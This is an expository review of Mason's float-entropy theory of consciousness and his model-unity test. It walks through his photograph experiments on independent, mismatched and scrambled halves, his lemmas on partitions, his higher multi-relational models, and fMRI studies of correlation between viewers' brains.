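Mason suggests that a suitable set of nodes in one person's visual cortex would also have model unity, which would fit how people experience the visual field as one. He reasons that experience strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others, so a brain that has long seen ordinary scenes is biased towards certain states. Photographs of ordinary scenes represent this bias.

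The analogy holds only if the regularities in a scene survive in the activity of the cortex, and photographs cannot show whether they do. A photograph's regularities come directly from the scene, and no pixel acts on any other. Mason acknowledged in 2015 that the cortex is more complicated, because some neurons respond to elaborate patterns instead of the brightness at one point. For example, two neurons that respond to edges at different angles could often be in different states even though they receive signals from the same spot. A search that used similar states to find neighbouring points might then fail to recover the visual field.

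It is also harder to say what U describes in a brain. In a photograph, the state of a node is a shade or a colour, so U describes how alike colours are. In a 2015 example, Mason reduced the colours in 600 photographs to nine mixtures of red and green and sampled five points from each photograph. The system was too large for his search, so he compared two versions of U he had made by hand. The better one had an EFE of 7.29 bits, against 7.98 for the other, and treated pure red and pure green as almost unrelated. A table like this could plausibly have something to do with the way colours look.

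If the nodes are neurons, however, U describes how similar their states are, and those states might be firing rates. Kleiner, in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, finds it "somewhat unclear" how such a table could explain why blue looks more like turquoise than like red. Firing quickly does not put a neuron in a blue state. He thinks the same difficulty can arise with groups of neurons.

Kleiner suggests that one can keep the theory by accepting that the items related by R and U are aspects of experience, whatever they look like in the mathematics. For this to work, he says, they have to be aspects that nobody can compare between people, such as exactly how blue looks to someone. Otherwise one could ask for evidence that a certain firing rate is a certain aspect of experience, and the identification would be open to doubt. This makes the theory coherent, but one has to assume the link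 between neurons and experience that one might have wanted the theory to explain. Overall, he finds the theory an interesting approach to how mind and matter are related, and thinks it might complement neuroscientific theories that leave out how the states of neurons relate to experience.

A related problem is how to tell whether a mathematical structure belongs to experience or is only a convenient description of it. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, point out that if a table of distances between colours satisfies the usual rules, so does the same table with every number doubled. Satisfying the rules is therefore not enough to show that a structure belongs to experience. They propose that it does only if some aspect of the experience changes in exactly the cases where the structure is not preserved.

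This is a demanding standard for R and U. Small changes to an entry often leave the ranking of the states unchanged, so the theory may give no reason to prefer 0.420 to 0.421 for U(black, dark grey). The exact values are therefore poor candidates for features of experience. Their order is a better candidate, since people can report that dark grey looks closer to black than white does. To meet the standard, Mason would have to show that such reports change when the order in the fitted table changes.

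### Which groups of neurons are the nodes?

Mason answers the question about neurons by saying that a node may be a group of them, as a byte is a group of bits. A single neuron may have no state that corresponds to a colour, but a group has many more states, and one of them might. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, and the table U for such nodes would have 523,776 free entries.

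The choice of groups can also affect the result of the unity test. Each group is a single node, and a partition cannot divide a node, so if a group contained neurons from both hemispheres, no partition could separate the hemispheres completely. Someone could therefore make a brain more likely to count as unified by choosing groups that span both hemispheres, unless the system itself determines which groups are right.

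In 2015 Mason looked for a rule that would do this. He took seven systems of points in photographs, with 400 photographs for each, and regrouped their nodes. For example, six nodes with two states can be combined into three nodes with four states, and both versions have 64 system states. Some regroupings combined nodes this way, and others split each node into two. He fixed the number of states per node and otherwise chose each regrouping at random. For both versions of every system, he calculated the EFE of between 5,000 and 400,000 randomly chosen models.

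In all seven systems, the lowest EFE was further below the average with the original nodes than with the regrouped ones, so the original nodes determined their best model more sharply. In most of the systems, they also gave a lower minimum EFE. Mason suggests that the right nodes may be the ones with the largest gap between the average and the minimum, the ones with the lowest minimum, or the ones that do best on some combination of the two.

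The study's seven systems used only five sets of data, because two of them used the same data as two others. Mason warns that the lowest value in a random sample can vary a lot, because models with a very low EFE are rare. The original nodes were single points in a photograph, and the alternatives were arbitrary combinations or fragments of points. In a brain, the harder choice would be between several sensible groupings, such as small and large clusters of neighbouring neurons. Mason did not test whether his rule works for that choice, or whether M keeps its sign when the nodes change.

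### A test on the two halves of visual cortex

In the 2019 paper, Mason proposed a test on brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small blocks of the brain called voxels, and each voxel would be a node. The visual cortex is a good place to try this because its layout differs so much from what people see. People see one undistorted scene, even though the picture is split between the hemispheres and distorted in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

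An experimenter would record the voxels at well-spaced moments while a person looked at many scenes, then fit R and U. If the theory is right, R might recover the layout of the scene as the person sees it, even where this differs from the layout of the voxels in the brain. The most informative entries would be for neighbouring points on either side of the middle of the visual field. Their voxels are in opposite hemispheres, so a high value in R could not be due to the voxels being close together.

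Mason proposed this test of the relationships two years before he defined model unity. The same recordings would also give μ for the partition into left and right visual cortex, and a negative value would count against a single model for the visual field. In 2021 he wrote that there was already some evidence that the two sides together would have model unity. But that evidence comes from photographs, which involve no signals passing through two hemispheres.

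The test has practical problems, some of which Mason points out. A voxel contains a great many neurons, and its blood flow is only an indirect measure of their activity. Breathing and heartbeat also affect blood flow in many places at once, which could look like a regularity across the two hemispheres. Computing time would keep the number of nodes small. With Mason's 2019 method, computing a single EFE value for twelve voxels with four levels of activity and 400 observations would take about eleven minutes.

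A literature search found no replication of the photograph experiment since 2021, no unity test on a larger system and no application to brain recordings. The search was not exhaustive, so such work may exist.

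## Two independent halves

Mason's second experiment is a small version of the Alice and Bob system. It uses the same six nodes as the first, but the top row (nodes 1 to 3) now stands for part of Alice's visual cortex and the bottom row (nodes 4 to 6) for part of Bob's. He took 200 observations of the top row and 200 of the bottom row from photographs.

He then combined each of Alice's observations with each of Bob's, which gave 200 × 200 = 40,000 observations of the whole system. For example, if Alice's row is all white in 20 of her 200 observations, it is all white in a tenth of the combined observations for each pattern in Bob's row. So the probability of each combination is the product of the two separate probabilities, and the mutual information between the rows is exactly zero. Matching each of Alice's observations with only one of Bob's would have left some accidental dependence between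 them.

| Model | Minimum EFE |
|---|---|
| Single model of all six nodes | 6.60773 bits |
| Alice's row | 3.04334 bits |
| Bob's row | 3.01893 bits |
| The two rows added together | 6.06227 bits |

The two separate models do better than the single model by 0.545 bits. No other partition has a lower μ, so M = −0.545 and the system does not have model unity. For a typical observation, about 98 of the 4,096 possible states fit the single model at least as well as the observed state does, compared with about 67 for the two separate models.

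In the first experiment, where both rows came from the same photograph, the single model took 5.53 bits and the best set of separate models took 5.97. Making the rows independent hardly changed the number of bits the separate models took, but it added more than one bit for the single model.

This is better evidence for the test than the four-node example was. The search had no information about which nodes belonged to whom, yet out of 202 partitions it chose the one between Alice and Bob. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because it should, if anything, have helped the single model, which has more free values. An incomplete search is a bigger concern, though the program would have had to miss the best single model by more than half a bit to get the sign wrong. The sample is also smaller than the 40,000 observations suggest, since each row still has only 200.

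Mutual information would have led to the same conclusion with far less computation. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect independent halves, but not that it works better than mutual information.

### Alike but separate

The two rows do not need separate models because they behave differently. Their best models are very similar:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Left and middle points | 0.984 | 0.844 |
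| Middle and right points | 0.859 | 0.969 |
| Left and right points | 0.734 | 0.719 |
| Black and dark grey | 0.234 | 0.219 |
| Dark grey and light grey | 0.391 | 0.406 |
| Light grey and white | 0.453 | 0.344 |
| Black and light grey | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Dark grey and white | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| Black and white | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The first three lines are entries in R and the rest are entries in U. No entry differs by more than 0.14 between the two models. In both, the three points fall in the right order along a line, and neighbouring shades are the most alike. The remaining differences are probably due to chance variation between the two samples.

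Mason notes that separate models can be virtually identical when only independence prevents model unity. If Bob had an exact copy of Alice's 200 observations, the two best models would be the same, but combining every observation with every other would still make the rows independent. Similarity between two systems is therefore not enough to make them one.

The similarity also helps explain the loss of 0.545 bits. A single model has to use one table U for all six nodes, which would cause a large loss if Alice's shades and Bob's were related differently. Here they are related in nearly the same way, so sharing a table probably adds little to the loss. Most of it must come from evaluating both rows by one total distance.

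### Why a single total costs more

For each observed state f, μ compares two sets of system states. A_parts(f) contains the states that fit both Alice's model and Bob's at least as well as f does, and A_whole(f) contains the states that fit the single model at least as well as f does. When μ is negative, A_whole(f) is larger on average.

Mason explains only informally why this should happen when the halves are independent, and the following argument is not in his papers. A six-node model has 15 pairs of nodes: three in Alice's row, three in Bob's and nine that cross between them. Suppose first that the distance omits the nine cross pairs and that both rows use the same U. The distance for the whole system is then Alice's distance plus Bob's.

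In a simple example, each row has only four possible states, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from its model, and both rows are currently at distance 2. The separate models accept a pair of states if neither distance is more than 2. The single model accepts a pair if the two distances add up to no more than 4.

| | Alice at 1 | Alice at 2 | Alice at 3 | Alice at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob at 1** | both | both | single only | neither |
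| **Bob at 2** | both | both (current state) | neither | neither |
| **Bob at 3** | single only | neither | neither | neither |
| **Bob at 4** | neither | neither | neither | neither |

The separate models accept a square of four states. The single model accepts those four and two more, in which a good fit in one row makes up for a bad fit in the other. It therefore narrows down the state by log₂ 6 − log₂ 4 ≈ 0.58 fewer bits. If Alice's row were at 1 and Bob's at 3, the separate models would accept three states and the single model would still accept six, a difference of one bit.

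The same thing happens whatever the distances are. If neither row fits worse than it does now, the total cannot be worse, so A_parts(f) always lies inside A_whole(f). This holds for every choice of R and U, including the best one, and letting each row have its own U can only help the separate models. Without cross relations, a single model can therefore match separate models but never do better. It can do better only if its cross relations exclude enough states to make up for the extra ones that the total lets in.

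When both rows come from one photograph, the cross relations can exclude many combinations of rows. One example is a state in which the top row is all black and the bottom row is all white. Rows of a single shade fit Alice's and Bob's models better than any others, so the two models together would put this state among the best 16 of the 4,096. The single model from the first experiment gives it a distance of 8.06, counting each pair of nodes once, which is worse than the average of 6.99 over all possible states. This low ranking makes sense for a single photograph, where a black row just above a white one is presumably rare. But Alice can easily be looking at something black while Bob is looking at something white, and a model that penalizes this combination fits worse every time it occurs.

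A single model cannot leave out the cross relations, because all nine pairs enter the distance whatever values R gives them. If nodes had only two states, *a* and *b*, setting R(i,j) halfway between 1 and U(a,b) would make the pair contribute the same amount to every state's distance. With four shades, some more alike than others, no value of R(i,j) does this, so chance matches and mismatches between Alice's shades and Bob's affect how well each state fits.

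### What independence adds

The argument so far applies to any two halves, but independence limits how much the cross relations can achieve. Suppose each half had a perfect model, which ranked that half's states from most to least probable. The probabilities of independent halves multiply, so any state that is at least as probable as the current one in both halves is also at least as probable overall. A perfect ranking of the whole system, with ties broken in the same order, would therefore accept every state that the two perfect rankings accept, and usually some others. No single model can have a lower EFE than a perfect ranking. So when the halves are independent, a single model can outperform the halves' own models only by making up for their faults.

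This happened in the four-node example when all three states were allowed. The relations between the two independent pairs let the single model separate some states that the pairs' own weak models had tied, and it outperformed those models even though the pairs had no real connection.

Three-node models are stronger but still imperfect. Alice's model must give all four single-shade rows the same rank, even if white rows are much more common than black ones. The argument therefore does not guarantee that M will be negative for every pair of independent halves. In the Alice and Bob experiment, any gain the single model made by breaking such ties was smaller than its losses.

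If the halves are dependent, their probabilities no longer multiply, and a perfect ranking of the whole can be better than two perfect rankings of the halves. A relational model can benefit from this only if R and U can express the dependence.

### The first lemma

The best partition has two useful properties, which Mason proves as his first lemma of model unity. Take a partition with the lowest μ.

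1. Each part with more than one node has model unity.
2. If M is negative and no other partition has an equally low μ, then no union of two or more of the parts has model unity.

The first statement holds because dividing a part that lacked model unity would give a partition with a still lower μ.

The proof of the second statement is similar. The union of all the parts is the whole system, which lacks model unity because M is negative. If some smaller union had model unity, a single model would do at least as well on it as the separate models of its parts. Merging those parts would then give another partition with a μ at least as low, which contradicts the assumption that the best partition is unique.

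Alice's and Bob's rows together lack model unity, but the lemma implies that each row has it on its own. If there were a third independent viewer, Carol, and the best partition consisted of the three viewers' rows, the lemma would also imply that no two of the viewers had model unity together.

The lemma, however, covers only unions of complete parts, not groups that take some nodes from one part and some from another. Any two nodes have model unity. They can only be divided into single nodes, which have the highest possible float entropy, so a single model of the pair cannot have higher float entropy. One of Alice's nodes and one of Bob's therefore have model unity, although they are independent.

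Mason recognises that a group can look unified until one considers the larger system around it, and says that one should then use the larger system's best partition. He also proves a second lemma about *maximal* subsystems, which have model unity but would lose it if they were any larger. If a system lacks model unity, has a unique best partition and has no overlapping maximal subsystems, then its maximal subsystems are exactly the parts of the best partition. But this result does not apply to his own Alice and Bob system. Node 1 and node 4 have model unity together, so some maximal subsystem contains both, and that subsystem is neither Alice's row nor Bob's.

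Model unity in a group of nodes is therefore not enough to show that the group has its own experience. One also has to know that the group is a part in the best partition of a wider system, and the theory has no rule for how wide that system should be.

### What follows for experience

If Mason's postulate is true and brains behave like these samples, Alice's states have one interpretation and Bob's have another. Alice's R relates the points in her view to each other, and Bob's R does the same for his. Neither R includes the distance between a point in Alice's view and a point in Bob's, so there is no common visual field in which her garden lies to the left of his, as should be the case for two people.

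Two independent halves do not imply exactly two experiences. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* describes the theory as a proposal for how brain states determine relations among qualia, the felt qualities of experience. So counting experiences requires a further premise. That premise cannot be that every primary model has its own separate experience, because then nobody would see and hear things together.

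A single model does not guarantee a single experience either. In 2019, Mason discussed the *inverted spectrum*, an old thought experiment in which Alice and Bob agree about which colours are similar, but one sees the colours inverted relative to the other. If the inversion preserves all the relations between colours, his theory gives no way to distinguish the two experiences. He also considered whether Alice's own brain might give rise to several versions of her consciousness, some with inverted colours and each unaware of the others. He offered this only as a hypothesis, and it seems extravagant, but it is compatible with his theory. Finding one best model for Alice's brain would therefore not by itself show that the brain has only one experience.

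Alice and Bob may also be separate for a simpler reason. Mason distinguishes a probability distribution that is inherent in a system from one that an outside observer applies to it. Someone can treat a stack of compact discs as a set of related states, but the discs are related only by being in the same stack. A brain is different because its connections make it settle into some states more readily than others. In the Alice and Bob experiment, Mason created the joint distribution by combining the two sets of observations. If a joint distribution must be inherent to matter to experience, Alice and Bob might not form the right kind of system, whatever the value of M. Mason leaves open how to decide when a distribution is inherent.

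A negative M for primary models is also compatible with unity at a higher level, where other models relate objects, sounds or words. In 2012, Mason described a moment of consciousness as the view of a coffee cup, the sound of the radio and the taste of the coffee all together. Separate primary models for sight, hearing and taste do not necessarily rule this out. But Alice and Bob are exactly independent, so a higher model has no relationship between them to represent. Any feature of Alice's row, such as whether it contains an edge, depends only on her nodes, so it is independent of every feature of Bob's.

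The test could still give the wrong result at that level. Suppose a higher-level model treated Alice's whole visual cortex as one node and Bob's as another, with the same range of states. It would have only two nodes, and any two nodes have model unity.

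## Halves that do not match, and halves that use different codes

Alice and Bob were exactly independent, but the parts of one brain nearly always affect each other to some degree. In his third experiment, Mason therefore looked at halves that do not match but need not be completely independent. He again used 410 photographs, six points and four shades, but in each observation he took the top row (nodes 1 to 3) from one photograph and the bottom row (nodes 4 to 6) from another.

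The best single model had an EFE of 6.73222 bits, while separate models for the two rows had a combined EFE of 6.14031 bits. No other partition had a lower μ, so M = −0.592 and the system does not have model unity. Each row by itself does, with an M of 1.260 for the top row and 1.331 for the bottom. When both rows came from the same photograph, the single model had an EFE of only 5.53 bits.

### Dependence without regularity

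For Alice and Bob, Mason had combined every top row with every bottom row. Here each top row occurs with only one bottom row, which leaves some accidental dependence in the data. Mason found that 16 top-row states occur exactly once among the 410 observations, so anyone who sees one of them and has the list of observations can look up the state of the bottom row.

These rare states alone can produce a noticeable amount of mutual information. Suppose one of them occurs with a bottom row that makes up 5 per cent of the observations. Seeing the top row then gives log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits about the bottom row. This happens once in 410 observations, so it adds about 0.01 bits to the average, and 16 such states would add about 0.17 bits. Top rows that occur only two or three times add more.

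None of this helps the single model much. One rare top row may happen to occur with an all-black bottom row and another with a mixture of greys. A long enough list could record every such pairing, but a relational model has only nine entries in R for relationships between the rows, and each entry has to suit all 410 observations. These entries can express a rule such as "these two points tend to have similar shades", but accidental pairings follow no such rule.

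The mutual information in these data is also a poor guide to how the rows are related in general. The standard estimate uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities, and it tends to be too high. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins twice, independently. There is a one in four chance that both coins land differently from their first toss on the second. Each coin then seems to determine the other, and the estimate is one bit. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that this bias arises because small samples are noisy and mutual information cannot be negative, so no estimates fall below zero to balance those above it.

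With 100 tosses of the coins, the average error falls to about 0.007 bits. But the error also grows with the number of states, as simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* show, and two rows of three points have 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint states. According to *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, even independent variables tend to look correlated when there are only about as many observations as joint states that effectively occur. Photographs favour some states, so the effective number is below 4,096, but 410 observations are still very few. In a simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the uncorrected estimate needed about 100 observations of each stimulus for every possible response. If the same ratio applied here, with the top row as the stimulus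 and the bottom row as the response, the estimate would need about 410,000 photographs. The best corrections reduced the ratio to about three, which would still require more than 12,000 photographs.

If the 410 observations in the third experiment are the complete joint distribution, the rows are dependent, and the experiment is a valid example of dependence without model unity. If they are a sample from a larger distribution, as brain recordings would be, the dependence is probably a chance effect that would fade as Mason added photographs. The experiment would then nearly repeat the one with Alice and Bob, and its M is similar (−0.592 against −0.545).

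Mason suggests that the result might apply to two parts of Bob's brain whose activity is dependent but not regular, at least until something like a shift of attention makes it more regular. But the dependence between parts of a brain would remain however long they were recorded, and the third experiment does not test that case.

Its method could still be useful as a control. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled its data 100 times to break the link between two variables, and the estimated information still did not fall to zero. It counted a result as significant only if the real data gave more information than all 100 shuffles. Mismatching the photographs is much like one such shuffle. Repeating it 100 times would show how much μ varies by chance, which Mason's single figure cannot show.

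### Scrambling the shades of one half

For the fourth experiment, Mason took the observations from the third and changed the shades in the bottom row according to a fixed rule. Every shade had to become a different one, and the rule could not preserve the order of the greys. This excludes turning the row into a photographic negative, because neighbouring greys are still neighbours in a negative. One rule that meets both conditions is:

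| Shade in the photograph | Shade after scrambling |
|---|---|
| Black | Dark grey |
| Dark grey | White |
| Light grey | Black |
| White | Light grey |

The scrambling increased the EFE of the best single model from 6.73222 to 7.31075 bits. For a typical observation, about 159 states now fit the model at least as well as the observed one, up from about 106. The figure for the separate models stayed at 6.14031 bits, so M fell to −1.170.

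The separate models are unaffected because the bottom row has its own table U, and relabelling that table in the same way as the shades cancels out the change. If black and white now occur together as often as dark grey and light grey used to, U can give black and white the high value. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* proves that relabelling node states throughout a system, and U along with them, leaves every float entropy the same. But relabelling U does not help when only half the system changes and the whole system shares one U. In the example above, the shared U would have to make black and white closely related for the bottom row and almost unrelated for the top row.

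Mutual information does not change, because its formula contains the same probabilities in a different order. The same was true of the two panels of lamps linked by a scrambled code.

The drop of 0.578 bits in M therefore comes entirely from the difference between the rows' codes, not from how much the rows depend on each other. A row's code is which shade stands for which level of brightness.

### Should the code matter?

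Mason regards this sensitivity as useful. He proposes that Bob's visual and auditory cortices are like the two rows in the fourth experiment. Each would have model unity, but the two together would not, at least at the level of primary models. The states of the two regions would then have different interpretations, which would explain why seeing is so different from hearing. In 2015 he had suggested that the two regions may be self-contained at the level where the brain defines images and sounds.

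This view has some merit. The postulate concerns interpretations, and a table U that applies to the whole system requires a given state to mean the same thing everywhere. If the state means different things in different regions, it seems right that a single interpretation should fit badly.

But this explanation of seeing and hearing conflicts with another part of Mason's theory. As with the inverted spectrum, the theory gives no way to distinguish two experiences if their elements can be matched one to one with all the relationships preserved. The scrambling rule provides such a match between the bottom row's model before and after the change, so the theory gives no basis for saying that the content of the bottom row's experience would differ between the two experiments. If the scrambling does not change what the experience is like, it cannot explain why seeing and hearing are unlike each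 other.

A real difference in structure could explain the mismatch. The visual field has two dimensions. Mason expects the auditory cortex to yield relations between musical pitches, and simple differences in pitch have only one dimension, so no relabelling turns one pattern into the other. But comparing the two fitted models would reveal this difference without M.

The sensitivity is also a problem within a single sense. Black is the same state in both rows of a photograph, but in a brain someone has to decide which states of two different nodes count as the same. For single neurons, firing rate is a reasonable choice, since it is a physical quantity that other neurons respond to. But Mason thinks the nodes may be groups of neurons. If each node is a group of ten, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the neurons of one group with those of another, and the theory doesn't specify which to use.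 A poor choice could make the left and right halves of the visual cortex appear to use different codes even if they represented the scene in the same way.

One possible fix is to try every relabelling of the states in one half and keep the one that gives the single model the lowest EFE. With four shades there are only 24 relabellings, and one of them would undo the scrambling and bring M back to about −0.592. But this search would give the single model more freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample, and with 1,024 states per node there would be far too many relabellings to try. Mason concedes that a future refinement might reduce the effect of such a permutation, but he does not expect one.

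The test's sensitivity to codes makes sense for finding out whether one pair of tables can describe a system, but it looks more like a fault if the aim is to find out which parts of a brain share an experience. Two regions could each determine the other's state and still fail the test because their states stand for different things.

### The missing experiment

None of Mason's experiments shows whether this would happen. In the fourth, the rows came from different photographs and also used different codes. To separate the two factors, one would take both rows from the same photograph, as in the first experiment, and scramble the shades of only one.

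| | Same code | One row scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Rows from the same photograph | M = 0.441 | not tested |
| Rows from different photographs | M = −0.592 | M = −1.170 |

Mason states that he carried out exactly four investigations, and this was not one of them. A literature search found no later report of it, so the outcome is unknown.

The existing figures suggest that M would be negative. The two rows took 6.14 bits in the third experiment. If they took about the same when they came from one photograph, the single model took about 0.6 bits fewer than the two rows in the first experiment. Scrambling added 0.58 bits to the single model's figure in the mismatched data, where there was hardly any regularity between the rows. It should add more when the rows match, because it would also damage the relationships between them.

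Suppose that a point in the top row always has the same shade as the point just below it. Before scrambling, U_f for this pair is always 1, so setting R to 1 gives a perfect fit. After the scrambling in the example, the possible pairs are black with dark grey, dark grey with white, light grey with black, and white with light grey. Their values in the U from the first experiment are 0.42, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.46. No single value of R fits all four, even though the shade of either point still determines the shade of the other. A single R would fit if the four values in U were equal, but then black would be as close to light grey as to dark grey, and the model would fit worse within the top row.

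The search might still find a compromise that keeps enough of the regularity to beat the separate models. In that case, the test would be less sensitive to codes than the fourth experiment suggests. Mason's account of seeing and hearing would also lose some of its support, because the untested combination of dependent halves and different codes is the closest of the four to sight and hearing in a working brain. What people see and hear is related, unlike rows from unrelated photographs. They hear a voice while they see lips move, and a crash while they see a plate hit the floor.

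A negative M would fit Mason's account better, but it would also confirm the objection. The scrambled rows would have exactly as much mutual information as the rows in the first experiment, yet the test result would be unity for one pair and disunity for the other. A version with a photographic negative would also be worth running, since it changes how the rows relate to each other but keeps the order of the greys within each.

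### Relating sounds to objects

If sight and hearing have separate primary models, their unity would have to come from a higher model. Such a model would minimize *multi-relational float entropy*, which Mason defined in 2015 and generalized slightly in 2019.

This version of float entropy uses several pairs of tables, and a state counts only if it passes for every pair:

fe(f) = log₂ #{ g : C₀ and C₁ and C₂ and ... }

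C₀ is the original condition that g fits R and U at least as well as f does. C₁ is the same condition for a second pair, R₁ and U₁, and so on. The new tables describe new nodes, whose states depend on the states of the original nodes.

Mason gives an example with nine points in a photograph. Eight groups of three points become the new nodes. Each group could be in 64 states, but he reduces these to three: all the points have the same shade, they have different but closely related shades, or neither. R₁ relates the groups to each other, and U₁ relates the three new states. He did not run the calculation, but he expects R₁ to show strong relationships between parallel groups, which would be information about lines in the picture rather than single points.

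For sounds and objects, Mason suggests treating the whole visual cortex as one new node and the whole auditory cortex as another. Suppose Bob only ever sees a dog, a bell or a kettle, and only ever hears a bark, a ring or a whistle.

1. The primary model for sight gives the visual cortex's states an interpretation, so that some of them count as seeing a dog and others as seeing a bell or a kettle.
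2. The primary model for hearing does the same for the three sounds.
3. The higher model takes these objects and sounds as the states of its two nodes. R₁ has one entry, for how strongly the two regions are related. U₁ has an entry for each object with each sound, such as the dog with the bark.
4. A combination counts only if it passes the conditions for sight, for hearing and for the higher model.

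If the two primary models allow all nine combinations of an object and a sound, specifying one takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Now suppose each object always makes its own sound. If we set R₁ to 1, and U₁ to 1 for the three correct pairs and 0 for the others, only three combinations fit as well as the current one, so specifying one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Unlike a primary model, this higher model is not sensitive to codes, because renaming the sounds would only move the entries of U₁ to different places. The higher model can therefore represent the dependence between two regions that use different codes, as the account of sight and hearing requires.

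The table U₁ is so flexible that it lowers the float entropy even when there is no relationship to represent. It has a separate entry for each of the nine combinations, so it can rank them in any order, without ties. If the three correct pairs are equally common and take the first three places, the float entropy averages only 0.86 bits. But if sounds and objects are independent and all nine combinations are equally common, an arbitrary ranking still gives an average of (log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + ... + log₂ 9) / 9 ≈ 2.05 bits, which is 1.12 bits less than with no higher model. These calculations are not Mason's, but he warned that the definitions need care here because the two regions have different sets of states.

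More generally, an extra condition can remove states from the count but never add any. Including a higher model therefore cannot increase the minimum, and a lower minimum is not enough to show that sight and hearing are related. Mason proposes including only the conditions that lengthen the lower tail of the distribution of EFE values, so that the best model stands out more clearly from models chosen at random. He also suggests looking for clues in the brain's structure. Some neurons, for example, are active only when a particular object or sound is present. If these neurons were the nodes, every node would have the same two states, active and inactive, and R could relate the neuron for the dog directly to the neuron for the bark.

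Wiese objects that the seamless unity of the visual field does not show how sight and sound are unified. Mason can partly answer this by appealing to higher models. A shared primary model would correspond to seamless unity, and a higher model to a looser unity. This fits the fact that people can easily imagine hearing a bark without seeing a dog, since the primary model for hearing does not depend on the one for sight.

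A higher model does not explain why unrelated experiences are also had together. Someone can look at a ceiling while hearing a dentist's drill, and there is something it is like to have both experiences at once, even if ceilings and drills have no particular connection. A higher model describes which objects and sounds tend to occur together over a long period, whereas phenomenal unity is about what a person experiences at one moment. Mason would need to show that being included in the same higher model is enough for phenomenal unity, however weakly the two things are related.

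Mason has not yet defined model unity for higher models either. His definitions of μ and M in the 2021 paper cover only primary models, and he acknowledges there that little work has been done on the multi-relational theory. His published experiments contain no fitted higher model, for photographs or for sounds, so the part of the theory meant to unite sight and hearing remains untested.

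## Two people watching the same scene

In Mason's Alice and Bob experiment, the two viewers looked at unrelated scenes. Suppose instead that they look at the same photographs, and that Alice's three nodes register the top row of points in each photograph and Bob's three register the bottom row. Over 410 photographs, the data would be exactly the same as in the one-photograph experiment, where M was 0.441. By Mason's definition, Alice and Bob would then have model unity, although nothing connects their brains. Mason does not discuss this case, but the argument uses only his data and his definition.

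The photograph is a *common cause* of Alice's states and Bob's, just as the same air warms two thermometers on one wall. M cannot reflect this because it depends only on the joint distribution, not on what produced it.

The result looks even stranger in the fitted model, where the left-hand point of Alice's row has a relation of 0.982 with the point just below it in Bob's row, but only 0.730 with the far end of her own row. If the best model is the interpretation, as Mason postulates, there is a single visual field in which Bob's row lies directly under Alice's.

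The argument works without Bob. Three points on the photograph would give the same data as his three nodes, so Alice would have model unity with the lower half of the picture she is looking at. Six strangers who each register one point would have it too. It is much harder to accept that Alice shares an experience with a photograph than that she shares one with Bob, who sees the same things.

### How alike two viewers' brains are

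Alice's and Bob's nodes record the photographs without error. Real brains are noisier, so the objection matters more if two viewers' brain activity has much in common.

Hasson, Nir and colleagues (2004), in *Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision*, scanned five people while they watched half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They used the activity at each place in one viewer's brain to predict the activity at the same place in another's. Across the ten possible pairs, an average of 29 per cent of the cortical surface was significantly correlated, including areas well beyond those for sight and hearing. Part of this correlation came from a widespread response to gunshots, explosions and plot twists. After the researchers removed that response, 24 per cent of the surface still correlated. When five people lay in the dark for ten minutes with their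 eyes closed, the correlation was negligible.

Viewers' brain activity can correlate even when they watch at different times. Sherafati, Bajracharya and colleagues (2025), in *A high-density diffuse optical tomography dataset of naturalistic viewing*, used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 58 adults during ten minutes of the same film. The recordings come from projects that ran between 2012 and 2022, so some of the adults probably watched years apart. Their activity correlated most strongly in auditory and visual cortex.

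The similarity between viewers' brain activity depends on the film. Leipold, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*, analysed recordings from 318 people, covering 36 films or clips. The correlations between viewers differed from film to film in all three datasets, and varied most in the brain areas where they were strongest. In one dataset, a program used the pattern of correlations to identify which of eight films people had watched, and was right 62.9 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. If Mason's test were applied to such recordings, the result for two viewers might depend on which film they watched.

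The correlations are widespread but mostly weak. In the two datasets of *High performers demonstrate greater neural synchrony than low performers across behavioral domains* (2024), they averaged 0.062 and 0.038 (1 is a perfect match) over the whole brain and reached about 0.27 in primary visual cortex. In *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025), a component common to all viewers explained on average 7.9 to 20.9 per cent of the variation in activity, depending on the clip.

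Mason's figures give a rough idea of how much sharing his test requires. Suppose that Alice and Bob look at the same photograph for a fraction *q* of the time and at unrelated photographs otherwise. Each of them still sees ordinary photographs, so their separate models take about 6.14 bits in total, as before. The best single model takes 5.53 bits when they always share a photograph and 6.73 bits when they never do. No single model can do better on a mixture than the best model for each kind of moment, so its EFE is at least

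5.53*q* + 6.73(1 − *q*)

This falls below 6.14 only when *q* is above about 0.49. If Alice and Bob share less than about half of what they see, M is negative and they count as separate. Correlations of 0.27 or less suggest that real viewers might count as separate too, though the comparison is rough because scanner noise also hides regularities within each brain.

This helps Mason somewhat, since he thinks of a brain's distribution as the product of a long history, and most pairs of people see largely different things over a lifetime. But it would be odd if two people had separate experiences only because they had spent enough time apart.

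### When the two people interact

If Alice and Bob talk or play music together, their brains also influence each other, and this influence is hard to separate from the effects of common input. Researchers call the alignment of two people's brain signals over time *interbrain synchrony*. Varlet and Richardson (2026) review the field in *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* and report that it is still hard to tell whether synchrony reflects real coupling or is a by-product of shared behaviour. Two people may be responding in parallel to the same sounds and task. *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* (2025) adds that they may both be counting, or breathing in time with each other.

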